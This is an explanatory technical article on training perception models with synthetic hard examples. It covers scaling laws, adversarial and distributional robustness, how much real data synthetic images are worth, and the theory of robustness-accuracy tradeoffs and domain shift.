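# Training Perception Models on Synthetic Hard Examples: Real Data Saved, Robustness Gained and Accuracy Lost

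## Hard examples, real data and robustness: the basic ideas

A perception model is a program that turns sensor data, usually camera images, into a description of a scene. An image classifier gives a whole image one label, such as "school bus". An object detector draws a box around each object and labels it. Driverless cars, drones and medical imaging systems use perception models. Almost all of these models are neural networks that learn from examples people have labelled.

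Those examples are expensive, and the most useful ones tend to be the hardest to get. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study done at the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) describe training on every possible road condition as the only known remedy for unfamiliar scenes. They add that nobody can fully do this, because collecting and labelling the data costs too much and some condition will always be missing. So researchers also make synthetic examples, aiming for ones that the current model gets wrong. Whether these synthetic hard examples can replace real data depends a good deal on how one defines "hard", "robust" and "data saved".

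### How a perception model learns

A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. For each image, it computes a probability for every possible label, and a loss function turns those probabilities into one number, which is high when the correct label got a low probability. The training procedure calculates which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss, moves them all slightly, and repeats this with the next batch of images. After training, developers measure how often the model is right on test images not used in training. Clean accuracy is the score on unaltered test images from the same distribution as the real training data.

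More data lowers the error, but slowly. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) found that the error of image classifiers follows a power law, proportional to $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of training images and $\beta$ was about 0.31. At that rate, halving the error takes more than nine times as many images. Later work has mostly found power laws too, but with different exponents. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, cites exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 from another group, and notes that the power law appears only if researchers retune the model for each dataset size. On satellite and aerial images, *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025) found an exponent of just 0.03, so doubling the data removed only about 2% of the loss that more data could remove.

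Much of the reason is repetition. *Dynamic Reflections* (2025) lists redundant samples among the causes of power laws, along with the heavy tail of natural data, in which a few patterns are very common and a great many are rare. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, built about the simplest model that produces such curves, and the idea is short enough to give here. Suppose that scenes come in kinds, that kind $i$ turns up with probability $p_i$, and that the model gets a kind right once the training set contains it. After $n$ images the expected error is

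$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n,$$

which is the chance that the next scene belongs to a kind still missing from the training set. The common kinds drop out of this sum almost at once, while the rare ones stay in it for a very long time. Most of each new batch of real images therefore shows things that the model already handles. Making hard examples is an attempt to skip those.

### Three ways to make a hard example

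An attack algorithm can alter a photograph of a stop sign so that a network labels it as a speed limit sign, an example that Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) use in their survey *It Is All About Data*. The algorithm holds the network's parameters fixed, works out how each pixel would have to change to raise the loss, and changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. The altered photograph is called a perturbed example, and its original label is still correct because a person would still see a stop sign. Adversarial training adds perturbed examples to the original training images, or uses them instead of the originals, and recomputes the perturbations against the current model as it improves.

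A second approach generates a whole new picture. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, showed that a standard classifier recognised a school bus from the front but failed when the bus was very close or flipped over, including in real photographs. A generator, which learns the distribution of a dataset and produces new examples resembling it, can supply pictures of such buses on demand. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, steer a text-to-image generator towards pictures for which the classifier spreads its probability over many labels. For the prompt "school bus", the generator produced buses in odd colours early in training, and buses with odd shapes and viewpoints later.

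The danger here is that the picture contains no recognisable bus at all, in which case the label is simply wrong. Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, deal with this by running an object detector over every generated image and throwing away those in which it cannot find the labelled object. From the survivors they keep the image with the highest loss for a fairly weak classifier, edit its caption again, and repeat. One of their captions ends up with a dragonfly on a porcelain teacup. Accuracy on such images fell by about 45%, for much stronger classifiers too, so the weakness that Alcorn and colleagues found in 2018 has outlived the models they tested. (Sivakumar and colleagues built these images for testing and did not train on them.)

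The remaining route is simulation. A simulator stores a scene as a list of objects, lights and camera settings, and a renderer draws the picture. To get a cyclist in rain at dusk, a user lowers the sun, increases the rain and places the cyclist, perhaps half behind a parked van. The label is exact and no one has to add it by hand, because the program already stores the cyclist's position. *ALLUDE* (2026), a system for testing detectors, comes with nine such presets: noon, dusk and night under clear skies, and three strengths each of rain and fog. Alcorn and colleagues also used a renderer, turning 3D models until the classifier failed. Across 30 kinds of vehicle and street object, the classifier correctly labelled a median of 3% of random poses.

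Detectors can fail almost completely at dusk. *Worsening Perception* (2021) tested a detector on real photographs and reported its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed objects and false alarms. The score was 0.793 in good weather, 0.587 with heavy droplets on the lens and 0.043 at dusk. Vassilev and colleagues tested five newer detectors in simulation, with checks on real footage, and found that performance still dropped, most of all in fog and under a low sun.

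### Three meanings of "robust"

As Xiong and colleagues remark, researchers use the word "robustness" for several different things. The strictest is resistance to worst-case perturbations. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for a test image with correct label $y$, and $\delta$ for a change to the pixels of size at most $\varepsilon$. The robust error is

$$R_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\right].$$

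Robust error is the fraction of images for which at least one permitted change makes the model wrong. Researchers measure the size of a change in several ways, including $L_\infty$, the largest change to any single pixel value, and $L_2$, the Euclidean distance between the original and changed images. Robust error can never be lower than clean error, because leaving the image unchanged is always permitted. Researchers usually report robust accuracy, which is the accuracy on test images after a standard attack has perturbed them within the size limit. An attack can miss the worst change, so the reported figure is, if anything, too high.

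In a looser sense, robustness means accuracy on shifted test sets, which contain real images that differ systematically from the training data, such as sketches, foggy scenes or photos of another city. Nobody chooses these images to defeat the particular model, and the score is the average accuracy over all of them.

Another measure is performance on rare cases in the target environment, meaning the real conditions in which people will use the model and the distribution of inputs it meets there. Average accuracy barely reflects failures on these cases. If one frame in 2,000 shows a cyclist in rain at dusk, a detector that misses every such cyclist loses only 0.05 percentage points of average accuracy. The same conditions can also make a mistake more dangerous. Vassilev and colleagues use a formula that gives a stopping distance of about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt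 for a car at 30 miles an hour with a one-second reaction time.

A gain on one of these often doesn't bring gains on the others, for a few reasons. Fog changes most of the image by far more than a typical $\varepsilon$, so good performance within that limit doesn't guarantee good performance in fog. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that across many models, accuracy on a number of shifted test sets rises with clean accuracy. But models with ordinary training have little or no resistance to perturbations, however accurate they are. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) concluded that more training data was the main help on natural shifts, and that resistance to perturbations helped in some situations, where the shift requires consistent answers on similar-looking images. Similarly, in a more recent test on traffic signs, *From Snow to Rain*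 (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found that training on realistic weather variation beat ordinary adversarial training in snow and rain.

The two goals sometimes conflict. Suppose that most waterbirds in a training set appear over water and most land birds over land. A classifier can then score well by looking at the background, a spurious feature that will mislead it where this pattern doesn't hold. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) reported that adversarial training can strengthen this reliance. One explanation is that a small perturbation can wipe out a subtle cue, such as the shape of a beak, more easily than a large area of blue, so training favours the background. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) later narrowed the claim. In its analysis, the harm depends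 on how easy each feature is to tell apart and how lopsided the data are, and with moderately lopsided data $L_\infty$ perturbations make the model rely less on the background. The experiments use artificial data with two features, so it is hard to say which case a real image dataset would fall into.

Training on generated images instead of real ones can raise accuracy on one shifted test set and lower it on another. The best ImageNet classifier that Askari-Hemmat and colleagues trained only on generated images scored 57.2% on a test set of artistic renditions, compared with 44.6% for one trained on real photographs. It did worse than the classifier trained on real photographs on a set of natural photographs that other researchers had picked for being difficult (13.4% against 29.4%) and on ordinary ImageNet photographs (55.1% against 82.6%).

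### Measuring the real data saved

Data savings are naturally measured in real examples. The real-data equivalent of a set of synthetic images is the number of extra real examples that would give the same improvement. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, similarly measured the benefit of pre-training language models by how much more data a model trained from scratch would have needed to match it.

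An invented example shows how to compute the number of real images that a synthetic set is worth. Suppose the error after training on $n$ real images is $2n^{-0.25}$. With 10,000 real images the error is 20%, and adding a set of synthetic images lowers it to 18%. Reaching 18% with real images alone would take $(2/0.18)^4$, or about 15,200, so the synthetic set is worth about 5,200 real images. If the set holds 50,000 images, there are five synthetic images for each real one, and each synthetic image is worth roughly a tenth of a real one. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar discount factor between 0 and 1 for the training data of language-model agents.

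The real-data equivalent depends heavily on the starting point. On the same curve, 160,000 real images give an error of 10%, and a synthetic set that lowers the error to 8% is worth about 230,000 more real images, though the gain is again two percentage points. The equivalent also depends on the test set. If the synthetic images help in fog but raise the error on clean images from 20% to 21%, their real-data equivalent on clean images is minus 1,800.

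An early estimate for rendered images came from *A Curriculum Domain Adaptation Approach to the Semantic Segmentation of Urban Scenes* (2018), which put the "market value" of a synthetic set of street scenes at no less than 450 labelled real images. The benefit vanished once the developers had about 1,000 real ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, have since fitted whole curves for generated images. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their formula is

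$$\frac{n_{\text{syn}}}{n_{\text{base}}}\approx 0.88^{\,n_{\text{base}}/5000}\left(2.53^{\,n_{\text{real}}/n_{\text{base}}}-1\right),$$

where $n_{\text{base}}$ is the number of real images at the start and $n_{\text{syn}}$ generated images match $n_{\text{real}}$ extra real ones. Starting from 5,000 images, it takes about 6,700 generated images to match another 5,000 real ones, and about 24,000 to match another 10,000. The exchange rate gets worse the more one buys. These fits are rough, as the authors say. Their formula for blood-cell images, with a base of 6,000, implies that about 3,300 generated images match 6,000 real ones, which contradicts their own finding that generated images are always worth less.

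Many published data savings are in synthetic images, not real ones. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) reports that training images with varied fog did as well as a full set with fixed fog, with 25% less data. All of that fog was simulated, so the saving is in synthetic images. The twentyfold saving that Askari-Hemmat and colleagues report on ImageNet is also in synthetic images.

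The computing time needed to make synthetic hard examples is easy to overlook. Sivakumar and colleagues' method takes 1.68 GPU-minutes per image for three rounds of edits, while an earlier method takes more than 19 for a single round. Even at the faster rate, 100,000 images take 2,800 GPU-hours.

The other is the real data used to train the generator. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the equivalence formulas of Wang and colleagues show how many generated images it takes to match the benefit of adding 26,000 real images to an initial 26,000. The number is about 850,000 if the generator was trained only on the images at hand, but about 40,000 with Stable Diffusion 3, which was trained on large outside collections. Differences between the two generators may explain part of that gap, but Stable Diffusion 3 also draws on a great many photographs that the count of 26,000 leaves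 out. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) compared images from an earlier Stable Diffusion model with relevant real images retrieved from LAION-2B, the collection on which that model was trained, and found that the retrieved images produced better classifiers. A wide training collection also does not guarantee that the generator has coverage, which means giving some probability to everything that occurs in the target environment. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) found that real and generated images may barely overlap, and called for rigorous checks against real data. Those checks need labelled real images too. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues trained on no real images, but used 50,000 labelled ones to decide when to generate more data.

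## Theory: why robustness needs more data and can cost accuracy

Adversarial training often works on the training images but fails on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network this way on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. It resisted attacks on nearly all of those images but on only 47% of test images, which was the best published robust accuracy at the time. Its clean accuracy was about 87%, so a training set large enough for a decent ordinary classifier was too small for a robust one. They explained the gap with a model simple enough to work through by hand.

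### One labelled image can be enough

Treat an image as a list of $d$ numbers, one per pixel and colour. There are two equally common classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and an image of class $y$ is

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g.$$

Here $\theta$ is a fixed pattern unknown to the learner, with entries of size about 1, and $g$ is fresh random noise with variance 1 in every entry. The noise level $\sigma$ can be as large as a small constant times $d^{1/4}$, so in a large image a single pixel gives almost no information about the class.

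Suppose the learner has one labelled image and uses $w = yx$, which is the pattern plus noise, as a template. It classifies a new image by multiplying matching entries of the template and the image, adding up the products and taking the sign of the total. The score, which is this total multiplied by the correct label, averages $d$ because the pattern matches itself in all $d$ entries. The template's noise also multiplies the new image's noise, but those products have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is only about $\sigma^2\sqrt d$. If $\sigma = c\,d^{1/4}$, this sum is about $c^2 d$, which is well below $d$ when $c$ is small. Schmidt and colleagues proved that the classifier's error is then at most 1%, with high probability.

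### Why robustness takes an average

An attacker who can change every entry by up to $\varepsilon$ does the most damage by shifting each entry by $\varepsilon$ in the direction opposite to the sign of its template weight $w_i$. This lowers the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, so the classifier withstands the attack only if the original score was higher than that amount.

The weights in a template from one image are mostly noise, with a typical size of $0.8\sigma$, so an attacker can lower a score that averages $d$ by about $0.8\,\varepsilon\sigma d$. The attack succeeds once $\varepsilon$ exceeds roughly $1.25/\sigma$, a threshold that approaches zero as $\sigma$ grows with image size. Without an attack, the noise in the template does little harm because it is unrelated to the noise in the new image, and their products cancel. The attacker chooses a perturbation that makes every product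 lower the score.

Averaging $n$ images, each multiplied by its label, gives the template $\theta + (\sigma/\sqrt n)\,g$. The pattern stays as it was and the noise shrinks. The attacker's gain from the noise falls to about $0.8\,\varepsilon\sigma d/\sqrt n$, which is below $d$ once

$$n > 0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2 \;\propto\; \varepsilon^2\sqrt d.$$

In an invented example, $d = 3{,}072$, $\sigma = 2.5$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and every entry of the pattern is $+1$ or $-1$. A template made from one image is practically never wrong on unaltered images, but an attacker can remove about 108% of its average score, which is enough to fool it on most images. Averaging four images reduces this to 65%, and averaging 25 reduces it to 50%. More images can't reduce it further, because an attacker can remove half the average score even when the template is the true pattern.

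### No learner can do much better

Perhaps averaging is just a poor method. Schmidt and colleagues ruled this out by showing what any learner is up against. Suppose that nature draws the entries of $\theta$ at random from a normal distribution. After $n$ examples, the best available description of a new positive image is a Gaussian cloud centred on some point $m$, and of a new negative image the same cloud centred on $-m$. The attacker subtracts $m$ from every positive image and adds it to every negative one. The two clouds now coincide, and no classifier can beat a coin toss. This attack is within the limit as long as no entry of $m$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, which is very likely when $n \le \varepsilon^2\sigma^2/(8\log d)$. For $\sigma$ proportional to $d^{1/4}$, the number of examples needed for robust classification therefore satisfies

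$$c_1\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\;\le\; n\;\le\; c_2\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d.$$

The lower limit holds for every model and any amount of computation. It also holds without an attacker who reacts to the classifier, since the proof uses one fixed change per class. The effect would be the same if the average image of each class shifted by up to $\varepsilon$ per entry in the target environment.

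The theorem establishes how the number of examples needed for robust classification grows with image size, but it doesn't give a usable count. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so $d = 3{,}072$ and $\sqrt d$ is about 55. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the factor $\varepsilon^2$, robust classification would thus take about 55 examples where ordinary classification takes one. With the constant from the proof included, 222 examples are sufficient at $\varepsilon = 1/4$, the largest attack that the upper limit covers, while the lower limit is well below one example.

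Even the growth depends on the kind of data. If every entry is either $+1$ or $-1$, a classifier can first round each entry to the nearer value. This undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough again. MNIST's handwritten digits are close to black and white, and Schmidt and colleagues needed far fewer of them to reach a given robust accuracy when they added a rounding layer. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

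They also trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 house-number photographs. On all three, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, the only set large enough for both accuracies to level off, clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

### Most of the extra data can be unlabelled

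In the Gaussian model, the extra examples average out noise, which mainly requires images rather than labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) applied this idea in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, using a procedure called self-training. An ordinary classifier, trained on the few labelled images, predicts labels for a large unlabelled set. The learner then averages the unlabelled images using the predicted labels.

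Wrong guesses do less harm than one might expect. If the guesses are right a fraction $q$ of the time, the average is roughly $(2q-1)\,\theta$ plus noise that vanishes as the set grows. A wrong guess shortens the pattern but doesn't turn it, and a linear classifier depends only on the direction. The proof needs $2q-1$ to be at least $1/6$, which means guesses that are right about 58% of the time. Carmon and colleagues showed that if $n_0$ labelled images suffice for reasonable clean accuracy, then the same $n_0$ labels plus

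$$288\,n_0\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

unlabelled images bring the robust error down to 0.1%. With labels on everything, the corresponding figure has a 4 in place of the 288. The growth with $d$ is the same, so self-training still needs many more images, but no more labels than ordinary classification.

Irrelevant images, however, increase the amount of unlabelled data needed. If only a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabelled set shows the two classes and the rest is pure noise, the learner needs $1/\alpha$ times as many relevant images, and therefore $1/\alpha^2$ times as many images in total. When half the images are irrelevant, the whole set must be four times as large.

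The image experiments fit this well. For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues used a classifier to pick 500,000 likely matches from a collection of 80 million small web images. They replaced the averaging step with robust training of a network on both the real and the guessed labels. Under attacks of 8/255 of the pixel range, robust accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. A fifth of the extra images gave roughly half the gain. Two popular ways of altering the labelled images, cutting out patches and applying automatically chosen distortions, added essentially nothing to robust accuracy.

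SVHN allowed a cleaner test because its extra images have labels, which the researchers could hide. Robust accuracy was 75.3% with 73,000 labelled images, 86.0% after adding 531,000 images without labels, and 86.4% with the labels restored, so nearly all of the benefit came from the images rather than their labels.

Generated images therefore became a candidate for the extra data, since a generator can supply any number of them and slightly unreliable labels seem tolerable. But Carmon and colleagues added real photographs that were not in the labelled set. A generator trained only on the labelled set can pass on its own errors, and training on more of its images does not average them out.

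### Features that predict well but are easy to alter

So far robustness has only cost data. Whether it also costs clean accuracy is a separate matter, and Zhang and colleagues' way of splitting the robust error helps to keep the two apart:

$$R_\varepsilon(f)=\Pr[f(x)\neq y]+\Pr\big[f(x)=y,\ \text{but } f(x+\delta)\neq y \text{ for some } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\big].$$

The first part is the clean error. The second, called the boundary error, covers images that the classifier gets right but that a small perturbation could make it get wrong. Both parts can fall together, so robustness and accuracy conflict only if, for some other reason, reducing the boundary error raises the clean error.

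In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a classification problem in which making a classifier robust lowers its accuracy. One feature of each example is $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the label $y$ 95% of the time. Each example also has $d$ weak features, each with variance 1 and mean $\eta y$, where $\eta = 3/\sqrt d$. With 3,072 weak features, $\eta$ is about 0.05. Each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but the standard deviation of their average is a third of the size of its mean, so the sign of the average gives the right label more than 99% of the time.

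An attacker who can move every feature by $2\eta$, about 0.11, shifts the mean of the weak features from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. Their average is then wrong more than 99% of the time, while the strong feature has hardly moved. A classifier can't correct for this, because the altered weak features look like unaltered ones from the opposite class. On unaltered examples, the strong feature disagrees with the weak ones about 5% of the time, and when it does, the weak ones are nearly always right. Under attack, they disagree about 95% of the time, and the strong feature is right. The classifier has to treat both cases alike, so if its clean error is $\delta$, its robust accuracy is at most $(95/5)\delta = 19\delta$. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% at most 76%. Relying on the strong feature alone gives 95% clean and robust accuracy.

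More data would not change this, because even the best possible classifier for unaltered examples, built with full knowledge of the distribution, is easy to attack.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that robustness need not cost accuracy on real photographs. They measured the distance between images of different classes as the largest difference in any pixel value. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest such pair was 0.212 apart, while the usual attack changes each pixel by at most 0.031. If all possible images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, then assigning each image to the class with the nearest member is right even after any change smaller than $r$, because the altered image is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the others. On this view, a classifier that is both robust and accurate exists,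 but current training methods fail to find it.

The existence proof is sound, but the measurement is weak support for its premise because it covers only the images in the dataset. Fifty thousand draws from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution would easily pass the same test, even though robustness and accuracy provably conflict there. With 3,072 noisy features, even the closest pair from opposite classes would differ by more than 3 in some feature, about 30 times the size of the attack. People's ability to recognise slightly altered photographs is arguably better evidence that a robust and accurate classifier exists. Tsipras and colleagues respond that people do worse than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use fragile cues that people ignore.

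Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached 99.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but 83.5% on its test images, where ordinary training reached 93.8%. The network had enough capacity to fit its training images, but some of what it learned didn't carry over to new ones, which again suggests a shortage of data. Dropout, a standard remedy that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised TRADES's robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and barely changed its clean accuracy.

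### Correct labels that still mislead

Too little data can make robustness and accuracy conflict even when a perfect classifier exists and every label is correct. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed this for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. Their model has more weights than training examples, so many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and the learner picks the set with the smallest sum of squares.

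Their smallest case has three features, with true weights $(1, 0, \theta_3)$. From the single training example $(0,0,1)$, the learner gets the third weight right and sets the other two to zero, so its only error is 1 in the first weight. Adding the example $(1,1,0)$, with its correct value of 1, forces the first two weights to add up to 1, and the smallest weights that do so are $(½, ½)$. This halves the error in the first weight, but the second weight, which was right, is now off by ½.

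The target environment determines which solution predicts better. If the two features vary independently around zero with variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, adding the extra example changes the expected squared error from $\lambda_1$ to $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)/4$. This increases the error whenever $\lambda_2 > 3\lambda_1$. With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 10$, for example, the error rises from 1 to 2.75.

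The general result has the same form. Let $v$ be the part of the true weights that the learner gains from the extra examples, $u$ the part it still lacks, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the features. The squared error was $(u+v)^\top\Sigma(u+v)$ and becomes $u^\top\Sigma u$, so the improvement is

$$v^\top\Sigma v + 2\,u^\top\Sigma v.$$

The first term is never negative, but the second can be when fitting the new examples shifts the learner's estimates the wrong way in directions that matter a lot for prediction. This cannot happen if all features vary equally and independently, or if the examples together determine every weight. The second condition is one reason to expect the problem to fade as data grow, and on CIFAR-10 Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean-accuracy gap between adversarial and ordinary training narrowed with more labelled images.

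Raghunathan and colleagues studied robust self-training as a remedy, which Carmon and colleagues had used on networks. An ordinary model labels a large unlabelled set, and the robust model is then trained to withstand attacks while staying close to the ordinary model's predictions on that set. The unlabelled images show which input directions matter in the target environment. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, the robust model's clean error never exceeds the ordinary model's, and its robust error equals its clean error.

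On CIFAR-10, compared with plain adversarial training, robust self-training with the same 500,000 web images raised robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5% and clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8%. Ordinary training reached 95.2% clean accuracy without the extra images, and ordinary self-training reached 96.4% with them, so robust self-training recovered about half of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. For rotated and shifted images, robust training alone raised clean accuracy slightly above the 94.6% of ordinary training, and adding self-training raised it to 95.8%.

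### When more data makes things worse

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, asked how the clean performance of an adversarially trained model changes as its training set grows. They returned to two Gaussian classes, with a linear loss, which goes on rewarding a higher score even when the answer is already right. In the simplest version every feature has mean $\mu y$, and they described three regimes:

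- With $\varepsilon$ well below $\mu$, every additional example lowers the clean loss.
- With $\varepsilon$ just below $\mu$, the loss falls, then rises, then falls again. The rise lasts longer the closer $\varepsilon$ is to $\mu$.
- With $\varepsilon$ at or above $\mu$, the loss rises with every example beyond some point.

In the last regime, the attacker can erase the whole average difference between the classes, so training against that attacker teaches the model to ignore real information, and more data reinforces this. Min and colleagues proved a similar result for ordinary classification error in a toy problem with two facing rows of points. Adversarial training gives no clean errors when $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the distance between the rows, but when $\varepsilon$ is larger, each added example increases the expected error.

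The evidence for the middle regime is weaker. The proof relies on a formula for the trained weights, $W\,\mathrm{sign}(a-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(a))$, where $a$ is a feature's average in the training data after multiplying by the labels, and $W$ is the largest weight allowed. If $a$ is positive but smaller than $\varepsilon$, the formula gives $-W$, yet a weight of zero has a lower loss under attack. If we use zero instead, the clean loss falls steadily for every $\varepsilon$ below $\mu$, and only the harm from larger attacks remains. The paper's simulations with ordinary classification error do show a rise followed by a fall for $\varepsilon$ between 0.7 and 1.0 times $\mu$, so the regime may exist for some other reason.

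Experiments on images do not settle which regime applies. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary training when training images were few, most clearly on MNIST, but lower clean accuracy when there were many. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between the two methods shrank with more data. Both findings can be true if the gap first grows and then shrinks as data is added, which is how Raghunathan and colleagues describe Min and colleagues' result for weak attacks.

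### What carries over to real images

Zhang and colleagues' split of the robust error holds for any classifier on any data. The growth with $\sqrt d$ is much less general, because it requires noise of a particular size and a learner that has to cope with almost any pattern $\theta$. Schmidt and colleagues themselves note that real images may be less noisy, and that a learner with good prior knowledge of what images look like could need fewer examples. A generator trained on a large outside collection might provide such knowledge.

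Robustness seems to require more data than accuracy alone in a wide range of settings. Xiong and colleagues reached this conclusion from a survey of 77 papers and found that the amount of extra data depends on the dimension and the distribution. They also found that most of the formal results rest on simple artificial distributions with unrealistic assumptions. The evidence that unlabelled images help doesn't depend on the Gaussian model, because results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN support it directly.

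The cause of the loss in clean accuracy is harder to identify. Tsipras and colleagues construct a case where the loss is unavoidable, while Raghunathan and colleagues construct one where it comes purely from having too few examples. The improvement with extra unlabelled images suggests that too few examples cause at least part of the loss on CIFAR-10. Nobody has shown that the rest would disappear with enough data.

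## Theory: when generated data can stand in for real data

Carmon and colleagues' guarantee covers extra images from the target environment, possibly mixed with some irrelevant ones. Generated images come from a different distribution, which may match the target closely or leave out whole kinds of scene. Training on one distribution and predicting on another was a problem before useful generators existed, for instance when a spam filter was trained on one group's email and used on another's.

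### Learning in one domain, testing in another

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave the classical answer. Call the distribution that supplies the training data the source, which here means the generator's distribution. For a classifier $h$, the error in the target environment satisfies

$$\epsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\epsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d+\lambda.$$

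The first term is the error on source images. The last, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined source and target error that any single classifier achieves. The divergence $d$ is based on how often two classifiers disagree with each other. Half of $d$ is the largest gap between the disagreement rates on source and target images, across all pairs of classifiers the learner could choose. With a source error of 2%, a gap of at most 10 percentage points and a $\lambda$ of 3%, the target error is at most 15%.

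Let $h^*$ be the classifier with the lowest combined error on the two domains. On target images, the error of $h$ is at most the error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree. That rate is at most $\tfrac12 d$ higher than on source images, where it is at most the sum of the two classifiers' source errors. Combining these inequalities proves the bound.

Measuring $\lambda$ requires labelled target images. A generator that often draws a van when prompted for a school bus would raise $\lambda$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, points out that reducing the divergence between the two distributions cannot lower the target error if even the best shared classifier is bad.

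The divergence is easier to estimate. One trains a discriminator to tell source examples from target examples, and the more accurate it is, the larger the divergence. On Amazon product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues found that this estimate tracked the error of a classifier trained on one type of product and tested on another. But they used linear classifiers. If the learner can choose from networks flexible enough to separate the domains perfectly, some pair of them gives the same label to every source image and different labels to every target image. Then $\tfrac12 d = 1$ and the bound doesn't limit the target error.

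### A generator that covers the whole target

*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) examines how much of the target distribution the generator's distribution covers. It assumes that a given image has the same label probabilities in both, so they differ only in which images occur and how often.

The density ratio of an image is its probability in the target divided by its probability under the generator. If the ratio never exceeds some number $C$, each mistake counts at most $C$ times as much in the target as in the generated data. The excess error, meaning the error above that of the best possible classifier, is therefore at most $C$ times as large in the target.

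Suppose that night scenes make up 10% of the target but 1% of the generated data, and that generated night scenes otherwise look like real ones. The density ratio is then 10 at night and about 0.91 by day. If a classifier has an error of 0.5% on generated test images, its target error depends on where the mistakes fall. If the error rate is the same by day and night, the target error is also 0.5%. If all the mistakes fall at night, the classifier is wrong on half of the night scenes, and the target error is 5%.

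More generated data can correct this kind of mismatch. Collecting 1,000 night scenes takes 10,000 images from the target or 100,000 from the generator, but generated images are cheap. If developers know the density ratio, they can also weight each generated night scene 11 times as heavily as a day scene during training. Odunlami and colleagues proved that when the density ratio is bounded, their guaranteed error falls at the same rate with generated images as with real ones, apart from a constant factor.

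The guarantee weakens if the ratio has no upper limit and only its average square is finite. For a model class that contains the true label probabilities, the guaranteed excess error then shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/8}$ instead of $n^{-1/4}$. Halving it takes 256 times as many images instead of 16 times. (Both rates are upper limits on the error, and actual training may do much better.)

In a toy version with points in the plane, the real data filled a ring and the synthetic data filled a disc containing that ring. Over 100 runs, networks trained on either kind of data improved at similar speeds. With small training sets, however, the results from synthetic data varied much more between runs, because the number of points that landed in the ring varied by chance.

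### A generator that misses part of it

Now suppose the generator never produces a night scene. The synthetic error then does not measure performance at night, and a classifier that makes no mistakes on generated images can still be wrong on every night scene, which gives a target error of 10%. More generally, Odunlami and colleagues proved that a flexible enough model class contains a classifier that is nearly optimal on generated data and nearly as bad as possible on the uncovered part of the target. Generating more images does not help, and neither does testing on generated images, because this classifier and a good one agree on almost everything the generator produces. If the generator covers none of the target and the labels are unambiguous, the target error can come arbitrarily close to 100%.

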